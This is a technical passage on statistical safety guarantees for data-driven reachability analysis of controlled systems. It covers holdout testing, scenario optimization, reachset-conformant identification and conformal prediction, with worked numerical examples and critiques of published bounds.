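Suppose the residual has the spike from the previous section, which reaches 0.19 at x = 0.95, and the spike is 0.002 wide, or 0.1% of the domain. The probability that 1,000 uniform draws all miss it is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If they do, the engineer would set ε to about 0.1, roughly half the true maximum.

The guarantee would still be correct, because with 1,000 draws it allows up to 0.3% of new draws to exceed ε at 95% confidence, and the spike accounts for only 0.1%. But a controller that held the state at 0.95 would be in the spike at every step. Lowering the chance of missing the spike to 5% takes 2,995 draws, and the engineer would have to know the spike's width to choose that number.

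A Lipschitz constant limits the height of any spike in the residual that the samples missed, but in many dimensions the limit is weak. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) show that a function with Lipschitz constant L can reach L·p^(1/d) even if it is positive on only a fraction p of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a residual exceeds ε on 5% of the ball, the excess can be 0.05L in one dimension and 0.78L in twelve. Guaranteeing that the excess is at most γ takes at least about (L/γ)^d samples. They conclude that turning a sampled guarantee into one that holds with certainty is rarely worthwhile. The same Lipschitz information would usually support a deterministic bound directly, as in the previous section.

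### From transitions to trajectories

The proof that a run stays in the tube requires the residual to stay within ε at every step. If the residual exceeds ε on a fraction p of the transitions the loop visits, up to a fraction K·p of the K-step runs contain at least one such transition. For p = 5% and K = 50 this is 250%, so the bound is vacuous. If the exceedances were independent from step to step, 92% of the runs would still contain one, so the pessimism doesn't come only from adding up probabilities. A run with an exceedance may still stay in the tube, because the tube allows for the worst error at every step, but the proof no longer applies to it.

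Keeping K·p at 5% over 50 steps requires p = 0.1%, which takes 2,995 independent transitions. Transitions within one run are not independent. For example, a robot might carry a heavy load in 5% of its runs and have a large residual at every step of those runs. Twenty recorded runs of 50 steps contain 1,000 transitions, but the chance that none of the runs includes the load is 0.95^20, or 36%. If the 1,000 transitions were independent, that chance would be negligible.

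Each run's trajectory therefore counts as one independent sample. The engineer records each run's largest residual over all K steps and sets ε to the largest of these values. With 59 independent runs, there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of new runs will keep every residual within ε. Because the induction from the first section uses the residual only at visited states, it covers each of those runs without a separate domain check. The number of runs required does not depend on K. Huang and colleagues also need at least 59 trajectories for their calibration, regardless of the horizon.

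### Where the draws come from

The same surrogate can have very different held-out maxima, depending on how the engineer collects the data.

Uniform draws cover the whole domain evenly, including regions that the plant never enters under the controller. Starting from [0.4, 0.6], the plant in the running example stays between 0.19 and 0.6 for ten steps, which is a fifth of [−1, 1]. A guarantee that residuals exceed ε on at most 5% of uniform draws therefore allows them to exceed ε on a quarter of that region. The mismatch is far worse in twelve dimensions, where a loop that uses half the range of each variable occupies 1/4,096 of the box, and 1,000 uniform draws have a 78% chance of placing no sample there.

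Exploration data can also mislead if they cover too narrow a range. If an engineer recorded the plant only between −0.3 and 0.3, the largest residual would be at most 0.009. The tube from [0.4, 0.6] would then reach up to 0.549 after one step, but the plant moves from 0.6 to 0.576, which is outside the tube. Huang and colleagues note that people often record exploratory inputs before they design the controller. A controller tuned for performance may then saturate its inputs and drive the state towards the edge of the reachable set, where there is probably little recorded data.

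Runs of the closed loop are the most relevant data. For starts in [0.4, 0.6], the residual along a run never exceeds 0.036. With that radius, the ten-step tube is [−0.095, 0.444], compared with [−0.512, 0.861] for ε = 0.1. However, collecting such data requires running the controller before it is verified, in a simulator or under supervision. The guarantee also applies only to that controller and to the distribution of starting states in the test.

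### Safety factors

Multiplying the maximum by a factor above 1 cannot increase the share of draws that exceed the radius, so the original guarantee still holds. The additional protection depends on how the largest residuals are distributed, and the test set contains few of them. Suppose 5% of new draws exceed the original maximum. If the share of residuals above a level t falls exponentially with t, doubling the radius squares the share, reducing it to 0.25%. If the share falls as 1/t², doubling the radius reduces it only to 1.25%. If the excess comes from a separate operating mode with much larger errors, doubling the radius may not reduce the share at all.

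In the example with the spike, a factor of 1.5 gives a radius of 0.15, which is still too small for the residual of 0.19. A factor of 2 is large enough, but it gives the radius of 0.2 from the previous section, and the tube then leaves the domain at step 4. The engineer could not have determined from the data which factor to choose. The Lipschitz term L·b from the previous section also enlarges a sampled maximum, but it follows from an assumption that others can examine.

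Lützow and colleagues similarly suggest a margin based on engineering judgement as an immediate safeguard when a design change makes old data unrepresentative, with no statistical guarantee until new measurements arrive. Their tests on a car brake also show that some bounds can need more enlargement than others. After doubling the gain of the pressure controller, they recorded one new run and refitted the bounds on six uncertain terms in the model. The bound on the pressure build-up rose from 1.30 to 1.71, a factor of 1.3, and the bound on the torque offset rose from 0.27 to 0.73, a factor of 2.7. The bound on the pressure offset stayed at 0.63. The other three bounds were zero before and after, and multiplying a zero bound by a safety factor leaves it at zero.

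### Testing a finished tube

A safety factor becomes much easier to defend if the engineer tests the resulting tube on fresh runs. This is the holdout method. It takes any fixed set or tube, draws M new samples, counts the k samples that fall outside, and computes an upper bound on the true violation probability. The bound is the largest e for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(M, i)·eⁱ(1 − e)^(M−i) ≥ β,

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the M samples. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k violations if the true probability is e. The bound holds with confidence 1 − β. With no violations, it is at most ln(1/β)/M, and 59 samples again give 5% at 95% confidence. With one violation, the same claim takes 93 samples, and with two it takes 124.

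Unlike the maximum-residual rule, this test can directly check whether runs stay in the tube. A run with a large residual at one step still counts as a success if the tube was wide enough to contain the run.

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues applied the method to sets fitted directly to simulated end states, without a surrogate. They divided 3,000 samples between fitting the set and testing it, and compared the result with wait-and-judge, a form of scenario optimization that uses all the samples for fitting. Wait-and-judge bounds the violation probability from the number of samples whose removal would change the fitted set. It therefore has to refit the set once for every sample. All the bounds have β = 10⁻⁹:

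| Samples for fitting / testing | Oscillator, 2 states | Quadrotor, 6 states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,900 / 100 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 2,990 / 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Wait-and-judge, all 3,000 | 0.035 | 0.051 |

Ten samples are too few to fit a good set, and ten test samples are too few to show that a set is good, since the bound would be 0.874 even without a violation. With a balanced split, the holdout bound was about half the wait-and-judge bound. It also took only 10 to 15 seconds to compute for the oscillator, compared with 22 minutes, and under a minute for the quadrotor, compared with 5.5 hours.

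They also tested a tube for a linear system with two states, using 1,500 trajectories to fit the tube and 1,500 to test it. A trajectory counted as a violation if it left the tube at any time, and 138 of the test trajectories (9.2%) did, below the bound of 14.4%. That tube would be too unreliable for most safety work, but the test measured its quality correctly.

### Scenario optimization and its link to conformal prediction

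Scenario optimization chooses the best design that satisfies a constraint from every sample, then bounds the probability that a new sample violates its constraint. Setting the radius to the largest residual is the simplest case. The only design variable is the radius ε, which we minimise subject to rᵢ ≤ ε for every sampled residual rᵢ.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the general result for one variable. If the engineer discards k of the N constraints, at most a fraction p of new draws violate the solution, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

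Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i)·pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β.

Setting k = 0 gives the maximum-residual rule, and the left side becomes (1 − p)^N. Discarding the k largest residuals leaves the next largest as the radius. Split conformal prediction, the subject of the next section, also selects a value by its rank. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) uses the tools of each theory to recover results of the other.

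Discarding samples matters because a single outlier determines the maximum. Lin and Bansal studied a neural network that predicts which starting states let three vehicles avoid a collision. When they required a safe set with no unsafe samples, it covered 56% of the volume at a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing some unsafe samples increased the coverage to 81% and lowered the safety level only to 99.974%.

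The same claim requires more held-out runs when there are more variables. For d variables and no discards, the sum goes from 0 to d − 1. A box with its own radius for each of six state variables therefore needs 208 runs instead of 59 for 5% at 95% confidence. An engineer can avoid this increase by fixing the ratios between the six radii beforehand, for instance from the training errors, so that the held-out runs determine only one overall scale.

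Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the holdout method with conformal prediction on an ellipsoid fitted to 1,500 samples of the oscillator. With β = 10⁻⁹, the averages over 50 trials were:

| Test samples | Holdout bound | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

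The conformal bound is larger because of how the comparison was set up. Conformal prediction requires the user to choose the error rate before seeing the data, but here the rate came from the observed number of violations. To allow for this, the comparison requires the guarantee to hold for every possible count at once, which divides the β available for each count by 1,501 or 15,001. This reduction is unnecessary when the user fixes the rate beforehand.

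Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak say that Lin and Bansal made this mistake by setting the conformal error rate from a random count. Their criticism of the derivation is right, but the inequality that Lin and Bansal finally use has the same form as the holdout bound, which is valid for an observed count. Lin and Bansal's numerical safety levels therefore do not depend on the faulty step.

In a second comparison, both methods adjusted the size of the ellipsoid for a nominal violation rate of 5%. With 72,347 samples, the scenario method discarded 3,231, and the two sets were almost identical. With 1,047 samples, the scenario method discarded six and reduced the volume by 0.2, while the conformal method reduced it by 3.2. The smaller conformal set had a weaker guarantee, since that sample size was chosen to keep the coverage only within five percentage points of 95%. The scenario method was also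 more conservative than necessary, because its number of discards came from an approximate formula, and the exact sum would have allowed 15.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak recommend the holdout method for a tight bound on an existing set, and scenario optimization for choosing the set and obtaining its guarantee at the same time. The holdout method seems the obvious first choice for an engineer who already has a surrogate tube and can simulate or record more runs.

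### Reachset-conformant identification

A box around the residuals does not represent where the errors come from. If a motor delivers slightly the wrong torque, for instance, the resulting errors in angle and velocity are related, but a box allows every combination within its bounds. Reachset-conformant identification instead places uncertain terms inside the model and makes them just large enough to account for every recorded run.

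Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, do this in four steps:

1. Take a fixed model and choose where uncertainty may enter, such as the initial state, the inputs or the measurements. Each uncertain term gets an unknown scale factor.
2. Simulate the model for every recorded run and linearise it along the simulated trajectory.
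3. Solve a linear program for the scale factors that minimise the size of the linearised model's reachable sets, subject to those sets containing every measured output.
4. Add a further error set to compensate for the linearisation, so that the nonlinear model can also reach every recorded output.

This is a scenario program, so its guarantee depends on the number of scale factors d and the number of runs n. The expected coverage is at least 1 − d/(n + 1). For a pendulum with five factors, 500 runs give 95% coverage with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, and 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. If the engineer designs the runs to excite the system, the guarantee applies to runs designed that way, not to normal operation.

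They compared the reachset-conformant model with a residual box on 50 data sets of 200 runs each. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the residual box produced sets about 30% larger per output dimension. Its coverage averaged 91% but fell below 90% in up to 16 of the 50 data sets, whereas the reachset-conformant model's coverage never fell below 90%. On measurements from an industrial robot, the residual box's sets were about 10% larger.

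The way the data were split probably explains much of the difference in reliability. The quadrotor experiment used 188 runs to shape the box and only 12 to set its final scale, which was enough to match the expected coverage of the other method. But the maximum over 12 runs varies widely from one data set to the next. With 100 runs for the final scale, the confidence in 90% coverage would rise from 72% to above 99.99%, but the box would also be larger.

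Lützow and colleagues showed that the method also works for neural surrogates, using the hydraulic unit of their brake. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the brake pressure, then added 18 uncertain terms to its biases and output. The linear program set 16 of the scale factors to zero, and the resulting sets contained all eight recorded runs. With d = 18 and n = 8, however, the formula for expected coverage gives 1 − 18/9 = −1, which guarantees nothing. They had also trained the network on the same eight runs, so none of the data were held out. They present the experiment as a demonstration of the workflow and say that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs. By their formula, 95% expected coverage with 18 factors would require 359 runs.

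Choosing fewer uncertain terms is often easier than collecting hundreds of runs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff used seven scale factors for the industrial robot instead of at least 24. With 200 runs, this raised the guaranteed expected coverage from at most 88% to about 97%.

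## Setting the error radius by conformal prediction

A tube can also use a single calibrated error radius. Split conformal prediction ranks the errors from held-out runs and sets the radius to the error at a chosen rank. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the next run stays in the tube, without any assumptions about the plant's equations, smoothness or noise. Taking the largest held-out error, as in the previous section, is the special case that uses the highest rank.

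### From ranks to a radius

A score is a number that measures how badly the surrogate predicted a run. Here the score S of a run is its accumulated error at one chosen step k, S = ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖, where x̂ₖ comes from a surrogate rollout with the same start. The method has three steps:

1. Train the surrogate, then fix it. Choose the score and the acceptable failure probability α.
2. Record n new runs, the calibration data, and compute their scores.
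3. Sort the scores and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For n = 100 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, so q is the 96th smallest score, or the fifth largest.

The guarantee requires the n calibration scores and the score of the next run to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if we reorder them. Independent runs from one distribution satisfy this. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores. It is at most the m-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is at most m, which has probability m/(n + 1). With m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, this probability is at least 1 − α. In the example, it is 96/101, or 95.05%. Using the 95th smallest of the 100 scores, the more obvious choice, would give only 94.1%.

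With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 runs, the required rank exceeds n, so no finite radius has the guarantee. With 19 or more runs and no tied scores, the probability that the new score is at most q exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The radius is therefore valid even when the surrogate is poor, although it will be large.

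As with the largest residual, the guarantee fails if the calibration data influenced the surrogate, even if it was only used to choose between trained models. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it is impractical for a neural surrogate because the model has to be retrained for every candidate outcome.

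### Learn, propagate, inflate

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, turn the radius into a tube as follows:

1. **Learn.** Choose a distribution over the starting set X₀, for instance the uniform one, and record runs from random starts. Train a ReLU network on some of the runs to predict one step, and compose it with itself to predict K steps.
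2. **Propagate.** Use a network verifier to compute sets Nₖ that contain the surrogate's prediction x̂ₖ for every start in X₀. An exact computation is slow, while an over-approximation is faster but looser. Splitting X₀ into smaller pieces helps with both.
3. **Inflate.** Compute q from the remaining runs and set Rₖ = Nₖ ⊕ B, where B is the ball or box of radius q.

The proof that coverage carries over from the score to the tube is short. Suppose a new run starts in X₀ and has a score of at most q. Write its state as

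xₖ = x̂ₖ + (xₖ − x̂ₖ).

The first term lies in Nₖ because Nₖ contains the prediction for every start. The second lies in B because its size is at most q. Their sum, xₖ, therefore lies in Rₖ. This holds whenever S ≤ q, which has probability at least 1 − α, so xₖ lies in Rₖ with probability at least 1 − α.

The verifier covers all the surrogate's predictions with certainty, so only the error bound is probabilistic. The recorded runs already include the plant's noise, so the engineer does not need a separate noise bound.

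In the running example, with starts drawn uniformly from [0.4, 0.6], the accumulated error at step ten increases with the start, from 0.054 at 0.4 to 0.146 at 0.6. 95% of the starts fall below 0.59, where the error is 0.140. With many calibration runs, q is close to 0.140, and widening the surrogate's interval [0.139, 0.209] by q on each side gives roughly [0, 0.349]. The true interval is [0.194, 0.355]. The step-by-step recursion gave [−0.512, 0.861] with ε = 0.1, and [−0.095, 0.444] with ε set to the largest residual seen along closed-loop runs.

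Much of the remaining excess is at the lower end, because the radius allows errors in both directions but the surrogate here always predicts too low. One remedy, based on an exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to calibrate the upper and lower errors separately, each with a failure probability of α/2. In the example, the error set becomes [0.056, 0.143] and the tube becomes [0.195, 0.352], which is almost the true interval and has the same 95% guarantee.

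Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on a cruise controller with six states, a quadcopter with twelve, and a biochemical benchmark with seven. For the cruise controller, training took two hours, calibration about 3 seconds, and the set computation about 10 seconds. They calibrated a separate radius for every state variable at every step and added up the failure probabilities. The quadcopter has 12 × 50 = 600 radii, so a 99% tube allows each one a failure probability of 1/60,000, which requires 59,999 calibration runs. They used 40,000, which can guarantee at most 1 − 600/40,001, or 98.5%, even if each radius is set to the largest observed error. The other two systems had enough runs. With a single score for the whole run, the number of calibration runs needed does not grow with the number of states and steps.

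For long horizons, propagation can become the slowest step. Nath and colleagues reduce the computation with a surrogate that is linear in a transformed state space. The verifier then bounds only two nonlinear maps, one into that space and one back, regardless of the horizon. For a 12-state quadcopter over 200 steps, the whole online computation took 0.7 seconds. An earlier method of theirs, which relied on network verification alone, took 2,153 seconds and gave larger sets. For a simulated swimmer with 28 states over 400 steps, the new method took 21 seconds.

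### What the probability averages over

The 95% in the guarantee is a probability over the start of the new run, the noise during that run, and the calibration set. This probability, called marginal coverage, describes repeating the whole procedure many times, each time recording 100 new calibration runs, computing a new q and testing it on one new run. An engineer normally calibrates once and uses the same tube for every later run, so the coverage of that particular tube is what matters.

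Whether a particular q is large enough depends on which calibration scores were drawn. Let t be the level that exactly 5% of new scores exceed. If q is the fifth largest of 100 calibration scores, it falls below t when at most four of them exceed t, which happens with probability 43.6%. Huang and colleagues cite this probability as the reason not to rely on marginal coverage for a reachable set that is computed once.

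The shortfall is usually small. For continuous scores, the probability that a new score is at most q follows a Beta(96, 5) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 95.05% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. For one calibration set in twenty, the probability is below 91.1%.

Recording more runs makes shortfalls in coverage smaller but not less likely. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to 0.7 points, but the chance of coverage below 95% rises to about 48%, because q tends to be closer to t and is about equally likely to be above or below it.

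To make a shortfall rare, the engineer must use a higher rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the exact condition, which is the inequality that scenario optimization uses for a single radius in the previous section, with p = α and β = δ. Here δ is the acceptable probability of a shortfall. If the inequality allows j discards, setting q to the (j + 1)-th largest score gives coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ. This guarantee is called training-conditional coverage, where "training" refers to the calibration data. For n = 100 and α = δ = 0.05, the inequality gives j = 1, so q is the second largest score instead of the fifth largest.

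Vovk also gives a simpler condition, which lowers the nominal failure probability from α to α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), but it requires many more runs. For α = δ = 0.05, the lowered value is positive only with more than 599 runs, whereas the exact condition can be met with 59.

Huang and colleagues tested both choices of rank on a linear system with five states. They repeated the calibration 1,000 times, with 100 new runs each time, and evaluated every threshold on the same million test runs. Fewer than 95% of the test scores were within the threshold in 44.2% of the calibrations with the marginal rank and in 3.7% with the training-conditional rank. The theoretical values are 43.6% and 3.7%.

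The higher rank makes the sets larger. The table combines the volume increases that they measured at the final step with the ranks and probabilities that follow from the formulas for α = δ = 0.05:

| Calibration runs | Marginal rank (from the top) | Chance of falling below 95% | Training-conditional rank (from the top) | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd | 43% | 1st | 39% |
| 100 | 5th | 44% | 2nd | 27% |
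| 1,000 | 50th | 48% | 39th | 6% |
| 5,000 | 250th | 49% | 225th | 3% |

In five dimensions, sets with 27% more volume are about 5% wider in a typical direction. That small increase in width seems acceptable for a tube that people will rely on for many runs.

These percentages apply to the score, and the tube often contains a larger share of the runs. The proof shows that a run with a score of at most q stays in the tube, but a run with a larger score may also stay inside. In the running example, starts between 0.590 and 0.594 have errors above q = 0.140, yet the state at step ten is still below 0.349. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, about 98% of the scores were within the training-conditional threshold, while the tube contained almost every run.

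The same slack helps explain why Nath and colleagues observed 100% coverage on all four systems with a 99% target. They calibrated their tubes on 100 runs, for which the marginal rank is the largest score. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the largest of 100 scores is too small for 99% coverage. Their result is encouraging, but a 99% guarantee with 95% confidence would need 299 runs.

Training-conditional coverage also requires more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration runs must be independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise the ranks in the calibration set may not approach the true ones. They also show that, for some scores, full conformal prediction has a probability of nearly α of drawing a data set for which coverage is zero.

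### Starts that always escape

The first section showed that a tube with 95% coverage can still fail every time from certain starts, and the calibrated tube in the running example does. At step ten, its upper bound is 0.349. The plant exceeds this value for every start above 0.594, about 3% of the starts, and for no others. A more representative calibration set would not change this, because q = 0.140 is already the exact 95% radius.

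If the unsafe region were everything above 0.35, the tube would miss it and the safety check would pass, but the plant would enter the region from every start above about 0.595. These starts make up only 2.6% of the draws, so the guarantee still holds.

An engineer might therefore want 95% coverage at every individual start. Vovk proves that if the starts come from a continuous distribution, any method that guarantees 1 − α coverage at every start, whatever the plant, must return an infinitely large set with probability at least 1 − α. A useful guarantee of this kind requires further assumptions.

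The reason is that the calibration data almost never include a run from the exact start in question. Suppose a second plant behaves like the first except from one very improbable start x, where it moves to some distant state y. The data will almost certainly look the same for both plants, so a method that has to cover y for the second plant must also include y for the first. This holds for every y, so the set has to include every state.

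Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method valid for every possible plant cannot return a small set even when the actual plant is smooth. It can do no better than ignore the data and return the whole space with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Avoiding this requires an assumption such as a Lipschitz constant.

The engineer can get coverage for each of finitely many groups by dividing the starting set into cells and computing a separate q for each cell from the runs that start there. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each cell then has coverage of at least 1 − α. In the running example, a cell from 0.58 to 0.60 gets a radius of 0.145, and its tube at step ten ends at 0.3545. Now only starts above 0.5994 escape. The start at 0.6 still escapes every time, but by 0.0006 instead of 0.006.

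Each cell needs its own calibration runs, at least 19 for marginal coverage and at least 59 for training-conditional coverage at 95% confidence. Ten cells are manageable with one state variable, but splitting each of six state variables into ten intervals would create a million cells.

Nath and colleagues face a similar choice because their robot follows many reference trajectories. They can calibrate on runs of a single reference, or pool runs over random references and reuse the resulting radius. A pooled radius has the stated coverage on average over references, so coverage on a difficult reference may be much lower. Pooling also enlarges the sets. For the 12-state quadcopter, the average log-volume rose from −43.0 with a single-reference radius to −35.3 with the pooled radius. If these are natural logarithms, the pooled sets are about 1.9 times as wide in a typical direction.

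### A safety theorem that assumes coverage at every start

The difference between average coverage and coverage at each start decides whether a recent safety theorem applies. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a controller together with a neural surrogate and then compute a lower bound on the probability that the closed loop stays safe. They sample N starts. Around the surrogate's rollout from each start they place balls with calibrated radii, and they call the start verified if none of the balls touches the unsafe region. If v is the verified fraction, the theorem states that the probability of a safe run is at least

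(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

The square-root term accounts for sampling only N starts. The factor 1 − α is meant to account for runs that leave their tubes.

The theorem assumes a trajectory-level guarantee of 1 − α "for every fixed initial state". As printed, the condition is that the tube avoids the unsafe region with this probability, but the argument needs the true run to stay in its tube with this probability from every start. The calibration does not provide that. Ma and colleagues draw the starts at random from the initial distribution, so their conformal bounds hold on average over starts. They also make no assumptions about the plant, and without any, the impossibility result above rules out coverage at every start with useful radii.

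Without the assumption, multiplying v by 1 − α is wrong, because the runs that leave their tubes may all begin at verified starts. For example, suppose a plant without noise has ten equally likely starts. Five are unverified, and the plant is unsafe from all of them. The run from one verified start leaves its tube and enters the unsafe region. The other nine runs stay in their tubes, so coverage is 90%. The product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, but the plant is safe from only four of the ten starts, or 40%.

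A union bound gives a valid replacement for the product v(1 − α). A run can be unsafe only if its start is unverified, which has probability 1 − v, or if it leaves its tube, which has probability at most α. The probability of a safe run is therefore at least v − α. In the example, this bound is 40%, which equals the true probability. The product exceeds the bound by α(1 − v), which is zero when every start is verified and grows as fewer are.

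Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, 1,000 calibration runs and N = 2,000 starts, for which the sampling margin is 0.030. The table compares their formula with the corrected bound v − 0.030 − 0.1, which holds with 95% confidence if the calibrated tubes really have 90% coverage:

| Verified starts | Published formula | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
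| 80% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| 50% | 40.2% | 37.0% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

The published formula overstates safety when fewer than about 72% of the starts are verified. Above that share, it is more cautious than the corrected bound, because it also multiplies by 1 − δ, whereas the corrected bound states the confidence separately. The comparison with other controllers would probably still hold after the correction, since the correction lowers the safety figure most for the controllers with the fewest verified starts.

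Marginal calibration does not ensure that the coverage condition holds for a particular calibration set. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 88.4%. Subtracting 0.116 instead of 0.1 allows for this, and the combined confidence is then 90%. If every start is verified, the bound becomes 85.4%.

If the only question is whether this controller is safe from random starts, the engineer can answer it more directly from the calibration runs. These have to come from the same closed loop and the same distribution of starts, so the engineer can count how many were unsafe. If none of the 1,000 was, the holdout bound from the previous section gives a safety probability of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, far above anything in the table. The tubes are still useful for showing which states the plant may reach from each start, and the engineer can check them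 against an obstacle that was not there when the runs were recorded.

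## Calibrating each step or the whole trajectory

In the running example, the conformal radius of 0.140 bounds the accumulated error only at step ten. A safety check usually has to cover every step, because a run that ends safely may have crossed an unsafe region earlier. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables over 50 steps, the tube has to contain all 600 state values at once.

An engineer can cover all the steps by calibrating one-step residuals and passing them through the tube recursion, by calibrating the accumulated error separately at each step, or by giving each run one score that covers every step. The surrogate can also predict the whole trajectory at once. These choices affect the width of the tube, the number of calibration runs needed, and when the radius remains valid.

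### One-step residuals passed through the recursion

As with the largest held-out residual, the score S of a run has to be its largest one-step residual over all K steps. Let q be the conformal quantile of the calibration runs' scores. With probability at least 1 − α, a new run has S ≤ q, and the tube computed recursively with error radius q then contains the run at every step.

If q covered only a single transition with probability 1 − α, the guaranteed probability at step k would fall to 1 − kα. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) passes a bound on the one-step residual through a recursion of this kind. In its theorem, the tracking error stays within the resulting bound with probability at least 1 − α "for each time step k". With α = 0.05, this does not imply that 95% of runs stay within the bound at every step, because different runs may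 leave it at different steps.

In the running example, the state decreases along every run, so the largest residual is the first one, 0.1x₀². Since 95% of the starts are below 0.59, q = 0.0348. The growth formula multiplies this by 6.51 over ten steps, so the radius at step ten is 0.227, compared with 0.140 for the accumulated error. The tube then reaches up to 0.436 instead of 0.349. If the unsafe region were everything above 0.4, the wider tube would fail the safety check, even though no run exceeds 0.355 at that step.

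The recursion is loose because it allows a residual of 0.0348 at every step. In the run that starts at 0.59, the residual has fallen to 0.0136 by the tenth step.

With the same runs and the same rank m, calibrating the accumulated error directly never gives a larger radius than the growth formula. Let Mₖ be the formula's multiplier at step k. Each run's accumulated error at that step is at most Mₖ·S, so the m-th smallest accumulated error, which is the direct radius, is at most Mₖ times the m-th smallest S, which is the propagated radius.

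One-step residuals are still useful when the controller is not yet fixed. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) calibrates on single transitions, then propagates worst-case disturbances to choose a planned trajectory, a tracking controller and a tube together. The accumulated error depends on the controller, so a single radius for that error would not fit every candidate controller.

### Accumulated error at each step, joined by a union bound

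Let Eₖ be the accumulated error at step k, and calibrate a separate radius qₖ for each of the K steps with failure probability α/K. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(Eₖ > qₖ for some k) ≤ K·(α/K) = α.

This inequality is the union bound. Enlarging the surrogate's set at each step by qₖ therefore gives a tube that contains the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. Hashemi and colleagues (2023) also used a separate radius for each state variable, which lowers the failure probability per radius to α/(nK) for n variables.

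A finite radius with failure probability α′ needs at least 1/α′ − 1 calibration runs. For 12 states, 50 steps and α = 0.05, the minimum numbers are:

| Calibrated quantity | Number of radii | Failure probability of each | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per run | 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| One error per step | 50 | 0.001 | 999 |
| One error per state variable and step | 600 | 1/12,000 | 11,999 |

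Even with 11,999 runs, a union bound over 600 radii means setting each radius to the largest error observed for that variable and step. With a single score per run, the engineer would use the 600th largest score from the same data. For 95% confidence in the tube from one particular calibration set, the engineer needs about 12,800 runs under the scenario formula for 600 radii, or 59 with a single score.

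The union bound is exact when different runs exceed the radii at different steps. If the same runs exceed all of them, the coverage is 1 − α/K, much higher than requested. This happens in the running example, where a start near 0.6 has a large error at every step. Each of the ten radii fails for 0.5% of starts, and these are the same starts at every step, so the coverage is 99.5%. The radius at step ten rises only from 0.140 to 0.145, because no start has an error above 0.146. If the errors had a long tail, the increase could be much larger.

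### One score for the whole run

To avoid the union bound, choose a positive scale σₖⱼ for each step k and state variable j, and let the score be the largest normalized error:

S = max |eₖⱼ| / σₖⱼ, taken over all k and j,

where eₖⱼ is the accumulated error in variable j at step k. The condition S ≤ q holds exactly when every |eₖⱼ| is at most q·σₖⱼ. The engineer enlarges the surrogate's set at step k by a box with half-widths q·σₖⱼ. A new run with S ≤ q is then inside the tube at every step. This single event has probability at least 1 − α, so there are no failure probabilities to add.

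The guarantee holds for any positive scales chosen before calibration, though poor scales make the tube wider. Tuning the scales on the calibration runs invalidates the guarantee.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) applies such a score to a chain of networks for a robot that plans parking manoeuvres from camera images. One network predicts how a compressed representation of the image will change under the planned inputs, and another converts these predictions into positions and headings. The score uses only the errors in these positions and headings, so one quantile covers the error of the whole chain and the networks don't need separate bounds.

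### Choosing the scales

Without scales, the largest error sets the radius at every step. In the running example, the radius would be 0.140 even at the first step, where no error exceeds 0.036. The table compares several choices for 95% coverage over ten steps, assuming enough calibration runs to estimate the quantiles accurately:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
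| Largest one-step residual, propagated | 0.035 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 19 |
| Accumulated error, union bound | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.145 | 199 |
| One score, no scales | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 19 |
| One score, scaled by standard deviations | 0.035 | 0.126 | 0.159 | 19 |
| One score, scaled by largest training errors | 0.035 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 19 |

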